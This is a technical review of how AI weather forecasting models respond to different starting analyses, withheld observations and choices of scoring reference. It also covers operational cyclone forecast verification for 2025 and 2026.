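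Practical obstacles could also have reduced the transfer. GraphCast takes two states six hours apart as input and Pangu-Weather takes only one, so the transfer lost half of the optimised information. Pangu-Weather also has no input for vertical motion, and Vonich and Hakim had to interpolate the states to its finer grid. They now regard the optimised states as partly a better analysis and partly compensation for GraphCast's errors, a change from their conclusion about the heatwave.

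Other details support that mixed view. On average, the changes strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Weather-balloon data independently suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak, so some of the correction may be real. However, adding the average change to every starting state reduced the error by only 1 to 2%, so nearly all of the benefit came from changes specific to each date. The changes also showed a faint imprint of GraphCast's internal mesh, which has no counterpart in the atmosphere.

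Vonich and Hakim considered whether their optimised changes to the initial conditions might resemble the tiny alterations that make image classifiers fail. They think this is unlikely, partly because those alterations increase a model's error, while their own changes reduce it. That argument is weak, since a change can exploit a quirk of the network whether it increases or reduces error. A better reason to think the changes are at least partly physical is their large-scale structure.

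Running the optimised states in a physics-based model, as Vonich and Hakim suggest, would be a stricter transfer test because its errors should have less in common with GraphCast's. Comparing the states with observations could test them more directly. If an optimised state is closer than ERA5 to the real atmosphere, it should agree better with same-hour measurements that ERA5 did not use.

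## Other analyses and missing observations

In daily use, a learned forecasting model has to start from whatever analysis is available, because its starting state can't be optimised against weather that hasn't happened yet. That analysis differs from the ERA5 states the model was trained on and sometimes lacks part of its usual data. Testers can imitate both problems by swapping one analysis for another or by withholding observations. These methods produce more realistic starting errors than random noise does, but the results are easy to misread because they depend heavily on what the tester treats as the truth.

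### The same model from different analyses

Seo and colleagues ran Aurora from ERA5, from the analyses of the American Global Forecast System (GFS), and from HealDA, a learned assimilation system. They made 24 forecasts from each source, starting at 06:00 UTC on the 1st and 15th of every month of 2023, and scored them all against ERA5. The errors in the height of the 500 hPa surface, in metres, were:

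| Lead time | From ERA5 | From GFS | From HealDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 5.95 | 12.17 | 10.36 |
| Day 3 | 17.70 | 24.92 | 23.14 |
| Day 7 | 61.33 | 66.21 | 67.08 |
| Day 9 | 79.10 | 84.43 | 86.00 |

Starting Aurora from GFS instead of ERA5 doubles the error at day one but adds only 7% at day nine. The percentage shrinks largely because the total error becomes much bigger, so it doesn't mean that Aurora recovers from the different start. At day seven, the forecasts from GFS have an error of 66.21 m, which the forecasts from ERA5 reach about 13 hours later, so starting from GFS still loses about half a day of lead time.

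The same conversion at day one gives a loss of just over a day. If the GFS initial conditions were simply less accurate, the growth relation would predict about the same loss at both times. Part of the early loss comes from the scoring.

### The advantage of being the reference

Let $s$ be the error of a starting state and $r$ the error of the verification reference, both relative to the true atmosphere. The squared error that a tester measures at hour 0 is

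$$\overline{(s-r)^2} = \overline{s^2} + \overline{r^2} - 2\,\overline{sr}.$$

When a forecast starts from ERA5 and is scored against ERA5, $s$ equals $r$ and the measured error is zero. If another analysis is as accurate as ERA5, with each off by 5 m and the two errors unrelated, its measured error is 7.1 m.

This advantage fades with lead time. By day three, the true forecast error might be 18 m from either start. The reference for that day has a new error of 5 m, mostly unrelated to the forecast's, so both forecasts score about 18.7 m. The effect of lasting differences between analyses doesn't fade in this way. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for learned weather models, scored ECMWF's physics-based forecasts against both ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis. For temperature near the ground, the choice of analysis still affected the scores at long lead times,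 probably because one analysis is biased relative to the other.

Seo and colleagues therefore caution that the lower errors of forecasts started from ERA5 do not prove that ERA5 is the more accurate analysis. Measurements that neither analysis has used are a more neutral reference. Gupta and colleagues, who built HealDA, compared six-hour forecasts from HealDA and ERA5 with later measurements from balloons, aircraft, surface stations and similar sources. HealDA's forecasts were slightly worse for every variable, most clearly for wind near jet-stream height, so some of HealDA's disadvantage is real.

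### What a learned analysis costs

HealDA is a neural network that turns 24 hours of observations, about 10 million numbers, into a global state with a grid spacing of about 100 km. It uses no background forecast and runs in less than a second. Gupta and colleagues trained it to reproduce ERA5 for 2000 to 2021 and tested it on 2022. Its 500 hPa heights typically differed from ERA5's by 4.8 m, compared with about 2.5 m for ECMWF's operational analysis.

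They then ran three unmodified forecasting models from each of 128 starting times, once from HealDA and once from ERA5 averaged to the same grid. FourCastNet 3 lost up to 12 to 18 hours of lead time when started from HealDA instead of ERA5, Aurora lost about 12 hours, and FengWu, another learned model, lost 18 to 24 hours.

The error curves from the HealDA and ERA5 starts ran nearly parallel. Gupta and colleagues also compared the errors of FourCastNet 3 scale by scale. Between two and three days ahead, the errors from HealDA stayed at about the same multiple of those from ERA5, so they grew at nearly the same rate. They conclude that the forecasting models handled the unfamiliar input and that the extra error came from HealDA's less accurate starting states. The parallel curves rule out a lasting problem with the unfamiliar input, but not a one-off loss of accuracy in the first day while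 the model adjusts to it, because such a loss would look just like a larger starting error.

The size of the loss also gives a rough estimate of ERA5's own error. For the 500 hPa height, FourCastNet 3 lost about 10 hours. If errors double daily, HealDA's starting error was about a third larger than ERA5's. If the two analyses' errors are also unrelated, their 4.8 m difference implies that ERA5's error is about 2.9 m, slightly more than its 2.5 m difference from ECMWF's operational analysis. HealDA was trained on ERA5, so it probably shares some of ERA5's errors, in which case ERA5's error would be higher than this estimate. ERA5's error would be lower if FourCastNet 3 removes part of HealDA's error early in the forecast.

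An analysis with a low total error can still be a poor starting point for a forecast. HealDA's humidity and low-level temperature were about as close to ERA5 as those of ECMWF's operational analysis. But HealDA's errors were larger in patterns about 2,000 km across, which matter most for later error growth, and smaller in the finest detail, which HealDA smooths away. FourCastNet 3 restored the missing detail during the forecast but could not correct the errors in the large patterns.

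HealDA did much better at large scales on a year from its training period than on the test year, a sign that it had partly memorised its training data. Twenty years of data cover only about 7,300 days, so they provide few independent examples of the global circulation.

### Blurred references

A tester could avoid favouring ERA5 by scoring every forecast against its own system's analysis. This is the World Meteorological Organization's standard practice for physics-based models, but it gives learned systems better scores for blurring their analyses.

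Gupta and colleagues showed the effect by rescoring forecasts against HealDA's analysis instead of ERA5. For humidity at 700 hPa, every forecast appeared to gain 12 to 24 hours of lead time, even ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, which has no connection with HealDA. In the upper troposphere and lower stratosphere, scoring each forecast against its own analysis made some forecasts started from HealDA look up to 20% better than those started from ERA5.

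For example, suppose a forecast's large-scale error has a variance of 1. The forecast and the truth also contain unrelated fine detail, each with a variance of 0.5. Against a sharp reference, the mean squared error is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. It drops to 1.5 if the reference is blurred and has no fine detail. The root-mean-square error falls by 13%, although the forecast is the same. If errors are growing by 20% a day at that lead time, the forecast looks as accurate as one with a lead time about 19 hours shorter.

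Scores for 500 hPa height are harder to inflate in this way because the field contains little fine detail. HealDA's height analyses have slightly too much small-scale noise, so using them as the reference left scores unchanged or slightly worse. A gain in humidity but not in height is a warning sign that the choice of reference is inflating the score. In the extreme case, a system whose analyses and forecasts were both pure climatology would get the best possible score against its own analyses.

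### Observations from after the start

An analysis can also contain information from after its nominal time. ERA5 processes observations in 12-hour windows, from 09:00 to 21:00 UTC and from 21:00 to 09:00, so its 12:00 analysis uses observations made up to nine hours later. ECMWF's operational analysis for the same time uses observations made up to only three hours later, because real-time forecasts can't be delayed to include more.

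*On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023) isolated this effect by running ECMWF's physics-based model from analyses with 6-hour and 12-hour windows. The longer window added about six hours of forecast skill. Later observations also help learned models. Gupta and colleagues found that FourCastNet 3 gained 3 to 6 hours of skill when it started from ERA5 at 00:00 and 12:00, which include nine hours of later observations, rather than at 06:00 and 18:00, which include three. When they moved HealDA's window back so that it ended at the starting time, the forecasts lost about three hours of skill. Each hour of later observations thus added between half an hour and an hour of lead time.

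Comparisons are fairer at 06:00 and 18:00, when ERA5 uses observations from only three hours ahead. Seo et al. and Gupta et al. both used such times for their main comparisons of starting states.

The windows also affect scores at individual lead times. Rasp and colleagues found that learned models' scores relative to ECMWF's zigzagged from one six-hour step to the next when forecasts started at 00:00 or 12:00. The first six hours stay inside one ERA5 window, so the network only has to imitate the physics-based model behind ERA5. The next six hours cross into a new window, where new observations shift the state in less predictable ways. A tester who scores only every 12 hours will not see this pattern.

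### Why WeatherBench 2 found little difference

Rasp and colleagues also compared learned forecasts for 2020 started from ERA5 with those started from ECMWF's operational analysis. Pangu-Weather and GraphCast each scored very similarly from either start, so Rasp and colleagues concluded that the models could cope with the change. This seems to contradict the losses of half a day or more in forecasts started from GFS and HealDA.

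The main reason is probably the size of the change. ECMWF produces its operational analysis with a newer version of the system behind ERA5, using much the same data. By the measure above, this analysis is only about half as far from ERA5 as HealDA is. GFS has its own forecast model and assimilation system.

Extra training on ECMWF's analyses explains less. GraphCast's developers had fine-tuned the operational version on them, but Pangu-Weather did just as well without such training.

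The choice of reference may matter more. WeatherBench 2 scores ECMWF's physics-based forecasts against ECMWF's own analysis so that they too begin with zero error. If it did the same for the operational versions of the learned models, each set of forecasts was scored against the analysis it started from, which would remove much of the early gap. Starting at 00:00 and 12:00 had the opposite effect because it gave ERA5 six extra hours of observations. That advantage had lowered GraphCast's root-mean-square error by up to 5%, a difference small enough to count as "very similar" on a scorecard.

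The findings are therefore compatible, since starting from a closely related analysis reduces forecast skill only a little, while starting from a more distant one loses half a day or more of lead time. Bonavita supports the first part with the result that Pangu-Weather still slightly outperformed the physics-based model between days three and ten when it started from ECMWF's operational analyses and was scored against them. A single experiment with all four analyses, one forecasting model and independent measurements as the reference would make the comparison more reliable.

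### Less accurate or only unfamiliar?

A new analysis can harm a forecast because it is less accurate or because it differs from the training data. *AIFS-SUBS* reports a test where only the second explanation seems plausible. ECMWF fine-tuned one version of the model on ERA5 alone and another on a mixture of ERA5 and operational analyses. Both versions then started from ERA5, which was also the reference, for 29 weekly forecasts between August 2025 and February 2026. The version fine-tuned on the mixture scored slightly lower three and four weeks ahead.

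The developers attribute the loss to the unfamiliar initial conditions. That is a reasonable guess, but the gap is small, the sample is short and the two versions differ in their training. Starting the mixed version from both sources would test the explanation directly. The current operational analyses became available only in May 2026, after the test had ended.

Pangu-Weather provides a clearer case. Gupta and colleagues started it from ERA5 states that they had averaged to HealDA's coarser grid and then interpolated back to Pangu-Weather's own. This removed fine detail but left the large-scale weather as accurate as before. FourCastNet 3, Aurora and FengWu lost at most about three hours when started from such smoothed states. Pangu-Weather became unstable during the first three six-hour steps, and its forecasts remained poor afterwards. The same happened when it started from HealDA's analyses.

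Pangu-Weather failed in the same way with HealDA and with coarsened ERA5, so the fault was in how the model responds to overly smooth input. If Gupta and colleagues had tried only HealDA, they might have blamed the analysis. Pangu-Weather also strongly damps random noise, so a model can pass a noise test and still fail when its starting state contains too little small-scale variation, a common defect of learned analyses.

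### Fitting the start to the model

Seo and colleagues developed a method for reducing these losses without retraining the forecaster. It is a form of domain adaptation, the machine-learning term for making data from one source suit a model trained on another. For Aurora with GFS, it works as follows:

1. Take the GFS state from six hours before the intended start and add an adjustable change $p$, which is zero at first.
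2. Run Aurora for six hours. The output is the new starting state.
3. Run Aurora for another six hours.
4. Use a second network, trained in advance, to calculate what instruments would have measured in both outputs.
5. Compare these values with the real observations and adjust $p$ to reduce the mismatch. Repeat 100 times.

If $L_0$ and $L_6$ are the mean squared mismatches at the start and six hours later, the method minimises

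$$\tfrac12 L_0(p) + \tfrac12 L_6(p).$$

It uses observations from up to three hours either side of each time, so the later group extends to nine hours after the start. Seo and colleagues also tried the method without that group. The errors in the 500 hPa height, in metres, were:

| Start | Day 1 | Day 7 | Day 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | 5.95 | 61.33 | 79.10 |
| GFS | 12.17 | 66.21 | 84.43 |
| GFS, adapted without the later observations | 9.16 | 65.17 | 85.21 |
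| GFS, adapted with the later observations | 6.62 | 62.48 | 81.82 |

The full method removes most of the gap at day one and recovers about 10 of the 13 lost hours by day seven. Without the later observations, it recovers only about 3 hours, and its forecasts at day nine are slightly worse than the ordinary GFS ones, though with 24 cases that may be chance. Most of the lasting benefit therefore depends on data from after the forecast starts. A forecasting centre that waited six hours for those data could instead start from the next GFS analysis and gain about six hours from that alone. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate the value of later information from the value of fitting the state to the model.

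Another variant replaced the real observations with 1% of ERA5's grid points, both at the start and six hours later. Aurora's day-one error was then 5.21 m starting from GFS and 4.91 m starting from HealDA, both lower than starting from ERA5 itself. The adapted states had in effect incorporated part of the reference from six hours into the forecast, so a better score than an ERA5 start does not prove that the analysis is better.

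The adapted states don't gain their advantage by blurring. Their share of small-scale variation in 500 hPa height was 58% higher than in ERA5, whereas the share in GFS was 6% lower. With such a large excess, some of the added detail may be patterns that suit Aurora but do not exist in the atmosphere. Starting a second model from these states would test this, as with the optimised GraphCast states.

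The method responds sensibly to the data it receives. Seo and colleagues shifted sparse temperature data over the Tibetan Plateau by up to 5 K in either direction. The adapted state warmed or cooled roughly in proportion, including at nearby points without data, and changed by less than about 0.08 K elsewhere. If the method pulled every state towards one ERA5-like pattern, the shifts would have had little effect.

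### Sensor outages and withheld data

Data from satellite microwave instruments were missing for parts of HealDA's test year. During those periods, its analysis error rose by about 5 to 10% for most variables and varied more for the height of pressure surfaces. If errors double daily, the forecasts would reach a given error roughly two to three hours sooner.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The short gaps may be real interruptions, but Gupta and colleagues suspect that the month-long ones are mistakes in the archive. The weather also changed between periods with and without data, so the outages may not have caused all of the rise. The gaps also don't show what would happen if we lost weather balloons, which measure wind, temperature and humidity directly.

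A data-denial experiment, which analyses the same dates with and without a chosen type of observation, is a cleaner test. Gupta and colleagues did this with processed products, such as winds estimated from the movement of clouds. When they withheld these products from the trained network, HealDA's error rose by 10 to 20% for most variables. After they trained the network further without the products, for about a tenth of the original training time, the increase shrank to between 3 and 6%.

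For the 500 hPa height, the error rose from 46.6 to 51.6 m²/s² before the extra training and fell to 49.3 m²/s² after it. Almost half of the increase therefore came from the network being unused to the gap, not from lost information. The higher figure is the error to expect on the day a satellite fails without warning, and the lower one is the error to expect once the developers have adapted the system.

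A physics-based assimilation system can handle missing data without retraining, because the missing observations drop out of the cost function and the background forecast supplies some of the lost information. HealDA has no background forecast, so a long outage affects it more. Gupta and colleagues point to FuXi Weather, another learned system, whose developers found a background forecast crucial when observations were sparse. In early versions of HealDA, however, adding a background forecast improved the starting states by only about 10%.

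The same experiment showed that some temperature and humidity values labelled as satellite measurements in the archive were actually a physics-based model's background interpolated to the measurement sites. The original HealDA had thus used forecast information that its design was meant to exclude. Without any of the processed products, the lead-time loss for the 500 hPa height grew from 10 to 13 hours. Anyone testing a system that supposedly uses only observations has to check that the data contain no model output.

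### Starting with almost no information

Seo and colleagues also started Aurora from the 1990–2019 average for the month and time of day, which contains no information about the day's weather. The forecasts had large errors, which shows that Aurora uses its starting state. When their method added real observations to this average, errors fell substantially at every lead time from one to ten days but stayed above those of forecasts started from ERA5. A short window of observations can therefore replace much, but not all, of a missing background.

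Adrian, Sanz-Alonso and Willett (2024), in *Data Assimilation with Machine Learning Surrogate Models*, tested sparse data over a whole year. They took ERA5 states for 2023, kept the values at regularly spaced points and added slight noise. Every six hours, they used these artificial observations to correct a short forecast from the original FourCastNet. When the points were 4.5° apart (about 500 km at the equator), they used only 0.3% of the full state.

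The resulting analyses remained stable all year and were much closer to ERA5 than a simple interpolation between the points. They also gave better forecasts for about the first two days, after which the difference was small. However, the test conditions were easier than real ones, because every point supplied all 20 of the model's variables, with little noise and none of the biases of real instruments.

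### Failures of the assimilation and of the forecaster

When Adrian and colleagues spaced the points 5° apart, the assimilation broke down after about 150 days. A simplified calculation shows how a small loss of data can have such an effect. Let $g$ be the factor by which an error grows between analyses and $\kappa$ the fraction that new observations remove. If each cycle also adds a new error $q$, then

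$$e_{n+1} = (1-\kappa)\,g\,e_n + q.$$

As long as $(1-\kappa)g$ is below 1, the error settles at

$$\frac{q}{1-(1-\kappa)g}.$$

For errors that double daily, $g$ is 1.19 over six hours. The error settles at about $2.5q$ if observations remove half of it each cycle, and at about $21q$ if they remove a fifth. If they remove only a tenth, the error grows by 7% per cycle without limit. Adrian and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Their method stays accurate if the forecaster is accurate for one step and the observations suppress error growth in every direction.

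The breakdown began near the eye of Typhoon Mawar, where FourCastNet predicted ever stronger winds and the observations were too sparse to correct them. FourCastNet and the assimilation both contributed, because FourCastNet produced impossible winds and the assimilation used them to start the next forecast. Even with points 4.5° apart, the team had to smooth every FourCastNet forecast inside the assimilation to keep the system stable.

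In a rarer failure, two of 1,432 forecasts started from the 4.5° analyses developed wildly unphysical values after about two days, even though the assimilation had apparently succeeded. Both failures began in Typhoon Khanun. A test with only 24 starts, like the one for Aurora, would very probably have missed them.

Forecasts from ERA5, climatology, simple interpolation, and analyses with points 2° or 2.5° apart did not fail this way, so something in those two analyses set off the failure. Low accuracy alone can't explain it, since climatology and the interpolated states were further from the truth on average. When the team moved the observation points slightly, the forecasts from the same two times were stable. They suspect that too few points lay near the typhoon to produce a realistic state, but they have no definite explanation. Starting a physics-based model from the same two analyses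 would help show whether the states were unusable or whether FourCastNet amplified a flaw that another model would have removed.

The two parts are harder to separate in systems that developers design and score as a whole. Gupta and colleagues collected published errors in the 500 hPa height for several systems, partly by reading them off charts. In metres, they are approximately:

| System | At the start | Day 5 |
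|---|---|---|
| Aardvark | 6.3 | 46 |
| FuXi Weather | 8.2 | 40 |
| HealDA with FourCastNet 3 | 4.8 | 33 |
| ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | 2.7 | 29 |

FuXi Weather starts from a less accurate analysis than Aardvark but has a lower error at day five. Its forecaster may be better, or it may produce smoother forecasts. The years and grids also differ, and the last two rows are ensemble averages, which lowers their day-five errors. A good five-day score is therefore weak evidence of a good analysis. Running the same forecaster from ERA5 as well, as Gupta and colleagues did, shows how much of the error comes from the initial analysis.

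GraphDOP cannot be tested this way because it predicts future observations directly and has no gridded starting state to replace. A tester can still withhold one type of observation and compare how much its forecasts worsen with how much those of a physics-based system worsen without the same data. Retraining GraphDOP without those data would then show how much of the decline came from the lost information and how much came from the model not having been trained with those observations missing.

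## Records of real-time forecasts

Weather services now run AI forecasting models every day, so their archives contain thousands of forecasts that nobody designed as tests. Each forecast started from a real, imperfect analysis and used only observations that had arrived before it ran. But nobody controls the error in that analysis, and a season of good or bad forecasts may be due to the model, the analysis, the storms or all three.

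### Which models run, and from what

Version 2 of AIFS went live on 12 May 2026, both as a single forecast and as an ensemble, according to ECMWF (2026). The ensemble version starts from the same ECMWF analysis as the control run of the physics-based ensemble, interpolated to a 31 km grid.

The German Weather Service has run its own learned model, AICON, in full operational use since 2 March 2026. *AICON* (Göcke, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes a 13 km model with three-hour steps, trained on a reanalysis made with nearly the same system as the service's operational analyses. AICON probably starts from those analyses. If so, its real-time input should resemble its training data more closely than it would if the model had been trained on ERA5.

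NOAA introduced a machine-learning version of its GFS ensemble in December 2025. Google DeepMind supplies cyclone forecasts to the National Hurricane Center. Its WeatherNext Cyclones model was trained on global analyses and a database of past storms, according to the abstract reprinted in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*. Both systems presumably start from an operational analysis, since ERA5 arrives days too late. *Enhancing AI-Based Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasting via Systematic Bias Correction* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Zhejiang observatory in China used a machine-learning cyclone system during the 2025 typhoon season.

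### Errors in the 2025 season

The hurricane centre first used learned models in its real-time work in 2025. Its verification report compares models on identical sets of forecasts and includes only models that were available at least two-thirds of the time. The only learned forecast in that comparison is the average of DeepMind's ensemble, which became available too late for the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific.

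These are the mean track errors that Cangialosi and colleagues give, converted to kilometres:

| Track error (km) | 12 h | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 96 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atlantic** | | | | | | |
| Official forecast | 38 | 58 | 91 | 151 | 211 | 312 |
| DeepMind | 36 | 49 | 77 | 123 | 207 | 321 |
| ECMWF, physics-based | 41 | 70 | 121 | 190 | 234 | 323 |
| GFS, physics-based | 50 | 85 | 146 | 238 | 410 | 671 |
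| CLIPER5 | 76 | 164 | 354 | 544 | 699 | 794 |
| Number of forecasts | 193 | 170 | 135 | 103 | 78 | 59 |
| **Eastern Pacific** | | | | | | |
| Official forecast | 33 | 51 | 76 | 97 | 144 | 207 |
| DeepMind | 34 | 51 | 72 | 84 | 105 | 162 |
| ECMWF, physics-based | 39 | 65 | 100 | 131 | 185 | 252 |
| GFS, physics-based | 35 | 56 | 101 | 145 | 220 | 295 |
| CLIPER5 | 60 | 133 | 276 | 428 | 599 | 748 |
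| Number of forecasts | 180 | 157 | 116 | 87 | 66 | 49 |

The intensity errors below are in knots of maximum wind (one knot is 1.85 km/h). HAFS-A is a physics-based regional model built for hurricanes, and Decay-SHIFOR5 is the intensity counterpart of CLIPER5.

| Intensity error (knots) | 12 h | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 96 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atlantic** | | | | | | |
| Official forecast | 6.1 | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
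| DeepMind | 7.1 | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 21.9 |
| HAFS-A | 7.2 | 10.7 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 21.8 |
| ECMWF, physics-based | 9.2 | 14.8 | 24.3 | 29.6 | 32.2 | 35.3 |
| Decay-SHIFOR5 | 8.4 | 13.7 | 22.9 | 31.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| Number of forecasts | 195 | 174 | 137 | 104 | 78 | 59 |
| **Eastern Pacific** | | | | | | |
| Official forecast | 5.4 | 7.9 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 14.5 | 14.2 |
| DeepMind | 6.3 | 8.6 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 15.9 | 16.7 |
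| HAFS-A | 7.0 | 10.6 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 12.0 |
| ECMWF, physics-based | 7.8 | 12.6 | 18.6 | 20.3 | 24.9 | 26.0 |
| Decay-SHIFOR5 | 7.3 | 11.7 | 16.8 | 19.3 | 22.8 | 24.3 |
| Number of forecasts | 180 | 157 | 116 | 87 | 66 | 49 |

DeepMind's model produced the most accurate track forecasts in the Atlantic up to three days ahead and in the eastern Pacific from two days ahead onward. Its five-day track errors in the eastern Pacific were 22% lower than those of the official forecast. Since the model starts from real analyses and is still this accurate, ordinary analysis errors can't be badly degrading its forecasts, at least for tracks.

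The number of forecasts overstates the amount of evidence, because forecasts of one storm made six hours apart tend to share their errors. If $\rho$ is the correlation between consecutive errors and fades geometrically with separation, $n$ forecasts are worth about

$$n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.8$, the 59 five-day Atlantic forecasts are worth about seven. DeepMind's 9 km deficit against the official forecast at that range therefore means nothing.

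Storms are also harder to forecast in some years than in others. In 2025, the official five-day intensity error in the Atlantic was 50% higher than in the previous five years, but the error of the Decay-SHIFOR5 baseline was 90% higher, so the official forecast's skill relative to that baseline rose from 32% to 46%. A tester who compared a learned model's raw errors before and after a change in the analysis it starts from could easily mistake a hard season for a bad starting state.

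### The 2026 season so far

Figures for the 2026 season are preliminary until the hurricane centre publishes its report. That will probably be in spring 2027, since the 2025 report came out in March 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) presents results up to 6 September compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre. Across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, DeepMind's track forecasts were more accurate than any other public model's, and its five-day track errors were up to 30% lower than those of the official forecasts. Its intensity errors were about the same as theirs.

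Most of the hurricane evidence must come from the Pacific. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts ten named Atlantic storms, of which only Isaias became a hurricane.

### Cyclone benchmarks

Chalumeau and colleagues' evaluation from October 2026 covers more storms and scores whole ensembles. It includes 125 cyclones from 2021 to 2023, for which the learned models started from ERA5, and 53 from 2025, for which the forecasts came from DeepMind's archives of operational models. All 178 storms reached hurricane strength, and each forecast began at least 12 hours before the first recorded wind observation, when the starting state contained little or no storm.

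In the 2025 group, DeepMind's FGN model gave the observed positions a higher probability density than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms that could be scored. The operational version of GenCast did so for 78%. The average log scores of FGN and the ECMWF ensemble differ by 0.93, so FGN's density at the true position was typically about $e^{0.93} \approx 2.5$ times as high. For 2021 to 2023, the best learned model's density was only about 1.2 times that of the ECMWF ensemble.

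The learned models' lead was larger in 2025, even though the earlier tests favoured them. Chalumeau and colleagues started every forecast at 00:00 or 12:00 UTC, when ERA5 gains most from later observations, a benefit that real-time starts lack. However, the storms, the learned models and the version of ECMWF's ensemble all differed between the two periods, so although the learned models kept a clear lead without ERA5, the comparison can't show that operational analyses do no harm.

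In the TCBench benchmark of January 2026, by contrast, NOAA's physics-based ensemble had better probabilistic track scores than the learned ensembles. TCBench tests forecasts one to five days ahead, including those of rapidly intensifying storms. Chalumeau and colleagues note that the two benchmarks use different models, seasons and scoring rules, so their rankings aren't comparable. Chalumeau and colleagues' own selection of storms also leaves out those that a model predicted but that never formed.

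### Good tracks, weak storms

The Florence experiment produced accurate tracks but storms that were too weak, and the same pattern appears in several operational records. In 2025, AIFS predicted cyclone tracks better than the official forecast but had no skill in predicting intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports an average wind bias of almost −29 knots for AIFS. FGN and the operational GenCast also underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times.

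DeepMind's cyclone forecasts are the exception, since their intensity errors were close to those of the official forecasts. This is probably largely because the model was trained on observed storm intensities as well as gridded analyses. A quarter-degree grid can't resolve the core of a hurricane, so training data that are only gridded don't include the storm's full wind strength.

The same limit affects the starting state, so a storm on that grid is already too weak at hour 0. Maier-Gerber and colleagues removed nearly all of the bias without changing the starting state. They trained a second system on storms from 2016 to 2024 to predict AIFS's intensity errors from its forecast fields. On the 2025 storms, the correction reduced the bias to about −2 knots and cut the average error by two-thirds, to about 11 knots. The forecasts must therefore contain most of the information needed to estimate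 a storm's strength.

The timing of an error can also help identify its cause. Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues (2023), in *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?*, examined Storm Ciarán, which struck northwestern Europe in November 2023. Four learned models predicted its track and central pressure well. But 48 hours into the forecast, their strongest winds were 25 to 26 m/s, compared with 34 m/s in ECMWF's analysis and 30 m/s in ERA5. The gap opened after about 30 hours, when the real winds strengthened quickly. Physics-based forecasts made with ERA5's own system did not have this bias, so neither the starting state nor ERA5's grid can fully explain it.

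The training method is a more likely cause. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* notes that smoothing helps AIFS predict tracks but weakens extremes, and it examines training on rollouts as a contributor to the smoothing. Göcke and colleagues gave up rollout training for AICON because it suppressed small-scale detail.

### Models that share an analysis

Two models that start from the same analysis share its errors, so a difference between their forecasts must come from the models. AIFS and ECMWF's physics-based model start from the same analysis. According to ECMWF, AIFS has substantially smaller errors in cyclone position than the physics-based model, but generally larger errors in intensity.

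Hurricane Isaias, which hit Florida in October 2026, is a more dramatic case. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the weather company HurriLab scored ensembles with the energy score, a version of the CRPS that uses distances between positions. DeepMind's models scored best, followed by the learned ensembles of ECMWF and NOAA. The two centres' physics-based ensembles came last by a wide margin and predicted landfall too far west and at least a day too late. If NOAA's two ensembles share an analysis, as ECMWF's do, then both centres' analyses were good enough for a much better forecast than their physics-based models produced.

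The starting states may still have affected the forecasts. A learned model's bias could have happened to offset an error in the analysis, as happened with the optimised starting states for GraphCast. The ensembles also create their spread differently, since AIFS adds random numbers inside the network. One storm is not enough to rule out either effect.

### Sorting forecasts by their initial error

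A tester can also sort past forecasts by the error in the storm's starting position and check whether those with larger starting errors ended up further off. This test needs the unadjusted forecasts rather than the official tables, because the hurricane centre adjusts most model forecasts before scoring them. A physics-based model's noon run finishes too late for the noon forecast, so the centre takes the 06:00 run and shifts it to match the storm's observed position and intensity at noon. If the 06:00 run put the storm 40 km too far east at noon, the whole track moves 40 km west. This adjustment removes the initial position error but leaves errors in the surrounding winds.

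Sorting forecasts by initial error can mislead if weak and strong storms are mixed. Suppose weak storms have initial errors of 60 km and three-day errors of 200 km, because their centres are hard to locate and their tracks are hard to predict. Strong storms have errors of 20 km and 100 km. Across all storms, each extra kilometre of initial error seems to add 2.5 km after three days, even if initial position has no effect within either group. The comparison must therefore be among storms of similar strength.

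Errors in the best track have the opposite effect. If true initial errors vary with a standard deviation of 15 km and smoothing of the best track adds an independent 10 km, the measured relation will be only

$$\frac{15^2}{15^2+10^2} = 69\%$$

as strong as the true one.

Past forecasts can also be sorted by the quality of the observations available. From 2021 to 2025, official Atlantic track forecasts were more accurate at every lead time when US coastal watches or warnings were in force. Cangialosi and colleagues attribute this to the additional data available for those forecasts, for instance from aircraft flying into the storm. But storms near the US coast also differ from those in mid-ocean in strength and surroundings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better starting states. The figures are also for human forecasters rather than learned models. Repeating the comparison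 for a learned model, with storms matched for strength and location, would be more informative.

### What changes from one run to the next

Consecutive forecasts contain a perturbation experiment that requires no new runs. Let $a_0$ be one analysis, $a_1$ the analysis six hours later and $F$ a learned model with a six-hour step. After $n$ more steps, the two forecasts for the same moment differ by

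$$F^n(a_1) - F^n\!\left(F(a_0)\right).$$

The difference between two consecutive forecasts for the same time is the model's response to a perturbation of $a_1 - F(a_0)$, the new analysis minus the model's earlier forecast for the time of that analysis. An archive with four forecasts a day holds more than 1,400 such experiments a year, and their perturbations all come from real observations and real assimilation. The relation is exact for a deterministic model with one input state. In an ensemble, the random numbers also contribute to the difference.

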